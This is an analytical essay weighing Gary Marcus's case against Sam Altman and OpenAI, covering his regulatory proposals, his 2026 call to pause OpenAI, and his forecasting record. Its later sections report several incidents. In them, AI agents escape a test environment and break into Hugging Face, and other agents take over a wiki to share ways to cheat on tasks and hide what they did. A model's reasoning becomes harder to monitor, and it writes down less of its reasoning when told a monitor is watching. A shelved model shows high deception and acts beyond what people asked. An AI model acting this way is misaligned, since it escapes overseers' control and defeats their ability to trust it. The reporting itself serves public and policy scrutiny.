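The weakest part of Marcus's case is his claim that Altman's warnings of catastrophe are a sales tactic. At the hearing Marcus faulted Altman for not stating his worst fear, but in 2025 he cited Altman's warning of "significant harm to the world" as a reason for governments to trust Altman less. He therefore faults Altman both for withholding such warnings and for giving them. Marcus's low opinion of the technology in *Taming Silicon Valley* is also dated. Publishers Weekly's review mentions one of the book's examples, in which ChatGPT told Marcus that one kilogram of bricks weighs the same as two kilograms of feathers. AI has improved a lot since then, but that makes regulation more urgent, and OpenAI itself says that Astra needs stronger safeguards even during development.

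Of his about eleven recommendations, Marcus thinks a permanent federal agency for AI with its own expert staff would do the most good. He told Hendrix that Congress is too slow to judge each new model, and that nobody would want senators studying the charts to decide whether a new weight-loss drug is safe. He would also require companies to test a system's risks and benefits before releasing it widely and to disclose what they trained it on. People would have the right to know how companies use their data, to refuse that use, and to share in the profits. He wants several layers of independent oversight, including a global agency, as well as public money for research into other kinds of AI and tax incentives for socially useful products. He says readers can help by boycotting companies that don't pay artists and writers.

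Marcus was more specific about some of this in his written answers to the Senate in 2023. He proposed that government inspectors be able to ask whether a particular work was in a model's training data, with the companies paying for the inspections. After perhaps three years, systems that could not trace and pay their sources would lose all access to copyrighted material.

Most reviewers were favorable. Publishers Weekly called the book "shrewd and levelheaded" and found Marcus persuasive on his more ambitious ideas, such as considering a universal basic income for people whose jobs AI replaces. The New Yorker included it in its best books of 2024, and Kirkus gave it a starred review. The Los Angeles Review of Books recommended it chiefly to readers new to the subject. The last three verdicts come from the page of Penguin Random House, which chose flattering ones.

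Michael Rosen of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote the hostile review, *AI in the Crosshairs*, for the Washington Free Beacon. He found the book one-sided and thought Marcus blamed the software for human failings. When Google's image generator drew Black founding fathers, Rosen attributed this to its programmers' assumptions, which Google then corrected. He also argued that the AI giants mostly want regulation because it locks out smaller competitors, and noted that Marcus "grudgingly admits" that Altman does seem to want his company regulated. Rosen prefers enforceable standards set by industry associations.

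His point about competition is serious, and Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that rules could burden small firms. In the book, Marcus quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who points out that sandwich shops and hairdressers face far more regulation than AI companies and still open by the thousands. That answers the claim that any regulation would kill startups, but it does not show that a startup could afford something like a clinical trial, although Marcus would exempt small research releases from nearly all of that. If large companies seek rules that suit them, as Rosen believes, that is a reason to keep them from writing the rules. His industry associations would have the same problem unless the big firms had little say in them.

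### Altman's character and his position

Marcus tends to mix two arguments. The first is that Altman has misled people, so lawmakers should give his advice little weight. The second is that the head of a company with money at stake should not set the rules for it, however honest he is. Marcus puts this second argument in the book as "the fox can't guard the henhouse."

The character argument depends on disputed episodes and on what Altman intended, and it gives lawmakers little guidance even if they accept it. Marcus agreed with much of what Altman proposed in 2023, and those proposals are just as good even if Altman may not have meant them. An honest successor would also have to satisfy investors and release products.

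The structural argument works even if Altman was sincere at both hearings. OpenAI's income depends on what it may release and when, and people easily persuade themselves that rules that suit them are right. For example, OpenAI did not have to deceive anyone to write its 2022 white paper, yet nearly every change it requested would have lightened its own duties. Altman made much the same point about control of OpenAI when he told Bloomberg, "No one person should be trusted here." That reasoning applies at least as well to the laws that govern the company.

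This argument applies to others besides Altman. Marcus told Hendrix that the "worst culprit" might be Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who warned that AGI could soon kill everyone but, Marcus said, did nothing to slow the race toward it. The argument also applies, less strongly, to Marcus himself, who wants public money for alternatives to the deep learning methods he has criticized for decades. Lawmakers should allow for his stake too, though it is mostly in being proved right.

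The main objection is that governments need developers' expertise. OpenAI told TIME that it had written its white paper at the request of EU policymakers, and the paper contained useful advice. One clause in the draft law exempted providers that banned high-risk uses, unless they had reason to think people might misuse the system anyway. OpenAI pointed out that this would reward companies for not looking for misuse. Officials who had never run such a system could easily have missed the problem.

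Marcus can accept this, because giving evidence is different from making the decision. Drug companies know their products best and submit the data, but the FDA employs people who can judge it and refuse approval. An AI agency would need similar staff, and Marcus told Hendrix that he did not expect Congress to create one soon. Until then, officials have to rely heavily on the companies they are trying to oversee. The White House's review of Astra, for instance, was voluntary, whereas Marcus wants outside reviewers with the power to hold up a release.

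## The 2026 call to pause OpenAI and the replies to Marcus

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday, September 3, 2026. The next morning, in *Pause OpenAI, now* (2026), Marcus wrote that Congress or the White House needed to shut the company down, "at least for a while." The post is the furthest he has taken his criticism. He thought Astra probably wasn't AGI and reminded readers that he had often counseled calm. He was "freaked out" by OpenAI rather than its technology, because he considered the company neither trustworthy nor responsible enough to look after what it was building.

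### The four grounds

Marcus started by repeating his charge that Altman cannot be trusted, citing the New Yorker investigation. He added no new evidence about Altman's own conduct, so this argument is only as strong as the evidence available before September.

Marcus gave more space to Astra. Models like it write out their reasoning as they work, and developers check this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehavior. Monitorability is how well people can follow what a system is doing by reading that reasoning. Marcus considered monitorability one of the few safeguards available, though not an especially reliable one, and accused OpenAI's management of trading some of it for better performance. He linked to a post by Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, for the data.

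OpenAI does not dispute the decline. Gizmodo quoted Astra's system card, which reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models." In one test, telling Astra about a monitor could make it write down much less of its reasoning. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports OpenAI's qualifications that much of the evidence came from tests in which researchers deliberately pushed the model to evade monitoring, and that the company had seen no sign that Astra was hiding a coded message in its reasoning.

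In its safety overview, OpenAI also said that Astra was significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions in realistic computer work. Marcus had said that monitorability fell particularly for destructive actions. Both statements can be true, because a model may misbehave less often and still be harder to catch when it does. This trade-off is risky in a product that OpenAI sells to work on its own.

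Marcus next cited, as a reason for the pause, an essay on X by Joshua Achiam, a prominent employee who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus read it as asking the public to accept that rogue AI is here to stay, and called it a request for a "hall pass." The essay is weak evidence about OpenAI because Achiam no longer worked there, and Marcus only presumed that he still owned a lot of its stock.

Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) prompted the post. In July, OpenAI had revealed that some of its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find help with the test. Reuters reported that other OpenAI agents had earlier taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board to swap ways to cheat on tasks and hide what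 they were doing. According to two people familiar with the matter, OpenAI officials had known for weeks and "kept it under wraps."

### OpenAI's account of the incidents

Marcus described the Hugging Face incident fairly. He pointed out that OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test, and he thought good security practice would probably have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the safeguards were reduced and supports his complaint about the company's internal security. In late May, one team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related problem in early July did not grasp what this meant, and testing resumed.

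He was less careful on September 16, when he wrote that Astra "seems to have been involved" in the attacks. OpenAI attributes them mainly to an internal research model that it never intended to release and, to a lesser extent, to GPT-5.6 Sol. It discusses Astra separately.

OpenAI's response to the July incident partly counters the charge of secrecy. The company disclosed its role one day after connecting its agents to the break-in. In August it published a technical report and called the episode a "warning shot." It also let outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigate. But OpenAI set the terms, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. The investigators had a few days on site, could examine roughly one week of events, and did not cover a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said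 these terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible.

OpenAI handled the wiki incident worse. Before the story ran, a spokesperson told Reuters that the company could not respond to a report it had not seen, and denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. If Reuters' sources are right, OpenAI already knew what had happened. A day later it acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reported that the company said its disclosure practices "need to expand" and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behavior. It promised a framework within weeks but did not say when it had learned of the incident.

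The lack of an industry standard is a reasonable excuse for not publishing every oddity found in testing, and US law did not require disclosure either. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report on the wiki from OpenAI, but would not say when. The lack of a standard does not explain the refusal described by Representative Pat Ryan, however. He said that he and a colleague, Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in whether it knew of similar cases, and that it had refused to answer.

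This ground is therefore the best supported of the four as a charge against the company, but it is weaker as a charge against Altman. Reuters attributed the silence to "officials." As chief executive, Altman is responsible for what they disclose, but that does not show that he chose to hide it.

### Receivership and a forecast

Marcus suggested putting OpenAI into something like receivership, in which an outsider runs a troubled company until it has fixed its core problems. He would not trust OpenAI again until it had replaced both Altman and Brockman, whose "questionable character" he thought the Musk trial had shown.

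Marcus did not say who would appoint the outsider, under what law, or what OpenAI would have to do to regain its independence. Courts usually appoint receivers to protect creditors or property, so a receivership for safety reasons might well need new legislation. Replacing the two men would not restore Astra's monitorability. Marcus's closing request was milder than his headline: he asked Congress to investigate OpenAI and consider sanctioning or even pausing it.

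Pausing one company also leaves its competitors running. Marcus called the problem "systemic," but he meant mainly the government. Brockman had said that the White House vetted and approved Astra. Marcus inferred from this that the reviewers weren't looking at monitorability. He admitted that he didn't know what they were looking at, and complained that nobody else did either.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a broader case for slowing down, writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer," as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI had already paused parts of its development after the Hugging Face break-in. Pachocki's statement makes a pause look less extreme, but it applies to every lab, whereas Marcus argued in that post that OpenAI in particular could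 not be trusted.

Marcus also forecast a "very high, certainly over 50%" probability of "a major cyber incident attributable to OpenAI" within 12 months. The period runs until September 2027, so it is too early to judge the forecast. It may also be hard to judge later, because he did not define "major" or say whether an attack by a customer using OpenAI's models would count. He gave no calculation. Two incidents in one year make his estimate plausible, though neither would necessarily have met a strict definition.

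### Rejecting both reassurance and alarm

Five days later, in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026), Marcus broadened his criticism and called for a public boycott of the technology. He argued that the leading labs were, by their own admission, doing something dangerous without public consent. He cited Pachocki, as well as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Marcus said he did not worry much about extinction himself, because he thought humans were too spread out and resilient.

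He held to that position in *Sam Altman says trust me* (Marcus, 2026), which he wrote on September 16 after waiting to appear on the BBC. The broadcaster had played clips of Altman, Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, and Senator Bernie Sanders, and Marcus believed none of them. Huang had argued that companies would hold back products until they were safe. Marcus answered that OpenAI was burning cash and had just released a less monitorable model. Sanders had said that AI was probably more dangerous than nuclear war. Marcus replied that a nuclear war would kill hundreds of millions of people by standard estimates, and that even if misuse of AI caused something like the Covid-19 pandemic, which killed between 19 and 36 million, it would kill about a tenth as many.

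Altman paused for a long time mid-sentence while explaining why the world should trust OpenAI to do the right thing. Marcus emphasized the pause, believing that Altman was working out how to bluff his way through the rest of the sentence. The pause is no better evidence about Altman's honesty than his manner at the 2023 hearing, which Marcus had read as sincere. Marcus had stronger evidence when he recalled that Altman himself told Bloomberg in 2023 that people shouldn't trust him.

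Marcus ended by endorsing the regulatory framework of Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, which he found more sensible than Sanders's "overbearing" proposal. His call for a pause therefore does not depend on the belief that AI will destroy humanity.

### The shelved model and the dismissed researchers

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar," as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked of it without checking with them. OpenAI had expected it to be a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and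 accessed apps*.

OpenAI's decision to give up a launch because of its own tests counts against Marcus. Twelve days earlier, he had written that he had "zero confidence" that Altman would do the right thing, and had offered Astra's release as proof that OpenAI would compromise safety for market share. Marcus could fairly answer that OpenAI wrote the tests, set the standard for passing them and made the decision alone, and that it spoke publicly only after the Wall Street Journal had the story. Those are reasons to want outside reviewers, but they don't make the decision evidence of recklessness.

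The second event may count in his favor. On October 9 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust." Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

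Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve monitorability, and the researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

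If the researchers are right, OpenAI punished people for helping an outside investigator in the field where Marcus had just accused it of cutting corners. That would strongly support his view that the company resists oversight. But if OpenAI's account is correct, it enforced ordinary rules on confidential information, which a company with dangerous technology has good reason to do. The researchers' version is more specific, but they have an interest in being believed, and employers often keep the details of dismissals private. For now, the case supports Marcus only weakly. Chan also does not report what part Altman played.

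### Altman's replies

Altman has answered Marcus mostly with insults, and the first came before they had any dispute about honesty. In March 2022 Marcus published an essay in Nautilus arguing that deep learning was hitting a wall. He recalled in *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?* that Altman took "a potshot" at him on Twitter the next month. Altman's phrase, which Marcus later quoted, was "mediocre deep learning skeptic." The joke was about Marcus's technical judgment and came a year before the Senate hearing.

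The better-known exchange took place in June 2025, after Altman published an essay saying that humanity was close to building superintelligence. Marcus posted a picture of Altman's head on a portrait of Elizabeth Holmes, whose blood-testing company Theranos collapsed after investigators found that its leaders had deceived investors. He wrote that Altman kept making bigger promises that were harder to keep, and asked whether Holmes had done the same. Altman replied, as Wilkins reports in *Sam Altman Goes Off at AI Skeptic*, "Can't tell if he is a troll ..." He said that "we deliver" while Marcus "keeps ordering us off his lawn," and pointed to hundreds of millions of happy users and the fifth-biggest website in the world.

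This is a good answer to the comparison with Holmes, since her product did not work and people found ChatGPT useful. Marcus conceded this when he replied that he would be praising OpenAI if not for the hype, "much of it fanned by you." But popularity does not show that Altman's predictions were sound, and it has no bearing on whether he was candid with the Senate or his directors. Neither insult answers the charge of dishonesty. Altman did respond to that charge in court and in his April 2026 blog post, but he was answering Musk's lawyers and the New Yorker, not Marcus.

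### Marcus's forecasting record

The strongest objection to Marcus is that he has often misjudged the technology. In his 2022 essay, he wrote that hallucinations and unreliability would persist, and that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, would not lead to AGI without a new paradigm. In 2023 he told the Senate that AGI was perhaps 50 years away. If he was badly wrong about what AI could do, Altman's talk of AGI, which Marcus took for hype, may have been foresight.

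For a while in 2025, Marcus seemed to be winning this argument. That August, OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many users. In *OpenAI's Waterloo?* Marcus pointed out that Altman had called the model a "significant step along our path toward AGI" and then, within days, told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term." Fortune (2025) noted that Marcus had warned of the limits of language models since 2019 and of a possible bubble since 2023. Others shared some of his doubts. Richard Sutton, an AI pioneer, called language models a "dead end," and Andrej Karpathy, who had helped lead OpenAI in its early years, expected AGI to take about a decade, as Fortune (2025) reported that October.

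Marcus concluded too much from this. In August 2025 he wrote that it was "safe to say that LLMs won't lead the way." That December he told an audience that LLMs were a "dress rehearsal" for AGI, and argued that they were not delivering the revolution their developers had promised and probably never would, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025).

Nine months later, OpenAI reported that *GPT-6 Astra* scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 99 percent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. Astra had also helped solve long-open mathematical problems, and AI has since proved major open problems. Brockman said that people might eventually see Astra as the start of AGI, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). Given these results, Marcus's description of Astra's gains as "relatively modest"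 was a poor judgment. He cited data showing that Astra followed the existing trend, but a model that follows a steep trend can still be a large advance.

Some of Marcus's predictions have held up. He usually said that scaling *alone* would not produce AGI, and OpenAI credits Astra to reinforcement learning and alignment research as well as to bigger training runs. This supports his narrow claim but not his broader one that deep learning was near a wall, since reinforcement learning on large neural networks is still deep learning. He was also right that GPT-5 would fall short of Altman's promises, and Altman's forecast of AGI during President Trump's term, which runs until January 2029, has yet to come true.

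Marcus's better defense is that his warnings never depended on how powerful the technology was. The journalist Casey Newton had accused AI skeptics in December 2024 of offering "phony comforts" when the evidence showed that AI was real and dangerous. Marcus replied in *Hard-forked!* that this was a false choice, because an unreliable system can still spread propaganda or pick the wrong target in a war. He denied ever saying that AGI would not come. He wrote that he would bet a lot on diminishing returns, but not "the entire species," and that even a 5 percent chance that he was wrong was reason to start preparing at once. Newton still had a point, because a lawmaker who believed Marcus's forecasts could easily have concluded that regulation was not urgent, whatever Marcus himself recommended.

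The charge that Altman hypes AI depends heavily on those forecasts. If AGI arrives soon, his statements were at worst early or exaggerated. Even if it doesn't, a wrong prediction is dishonest only if the speaker did not believe it, and Marcus has shown mainly that Altman changes his emphasis. In November 2023, Marcus celebrated a talk in Cambridge because he thought Altman had come to agree with him that the field needed new ideas. Such a talk is hard to reconcile with a steady campaign to oversell existing ideas.

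His other charges do not depend on when AGI arrives or what Astra can do. These include Altman's incomplete answer about equity, the directors' complaints and OpenAI's silence about the wiki. The argument for outside oversight does not depend on a forecast either. The complaint about monitorability is stronger if Marcus underrated the technology, because a more capable model can do more damage when nobody can follow its reasoning.
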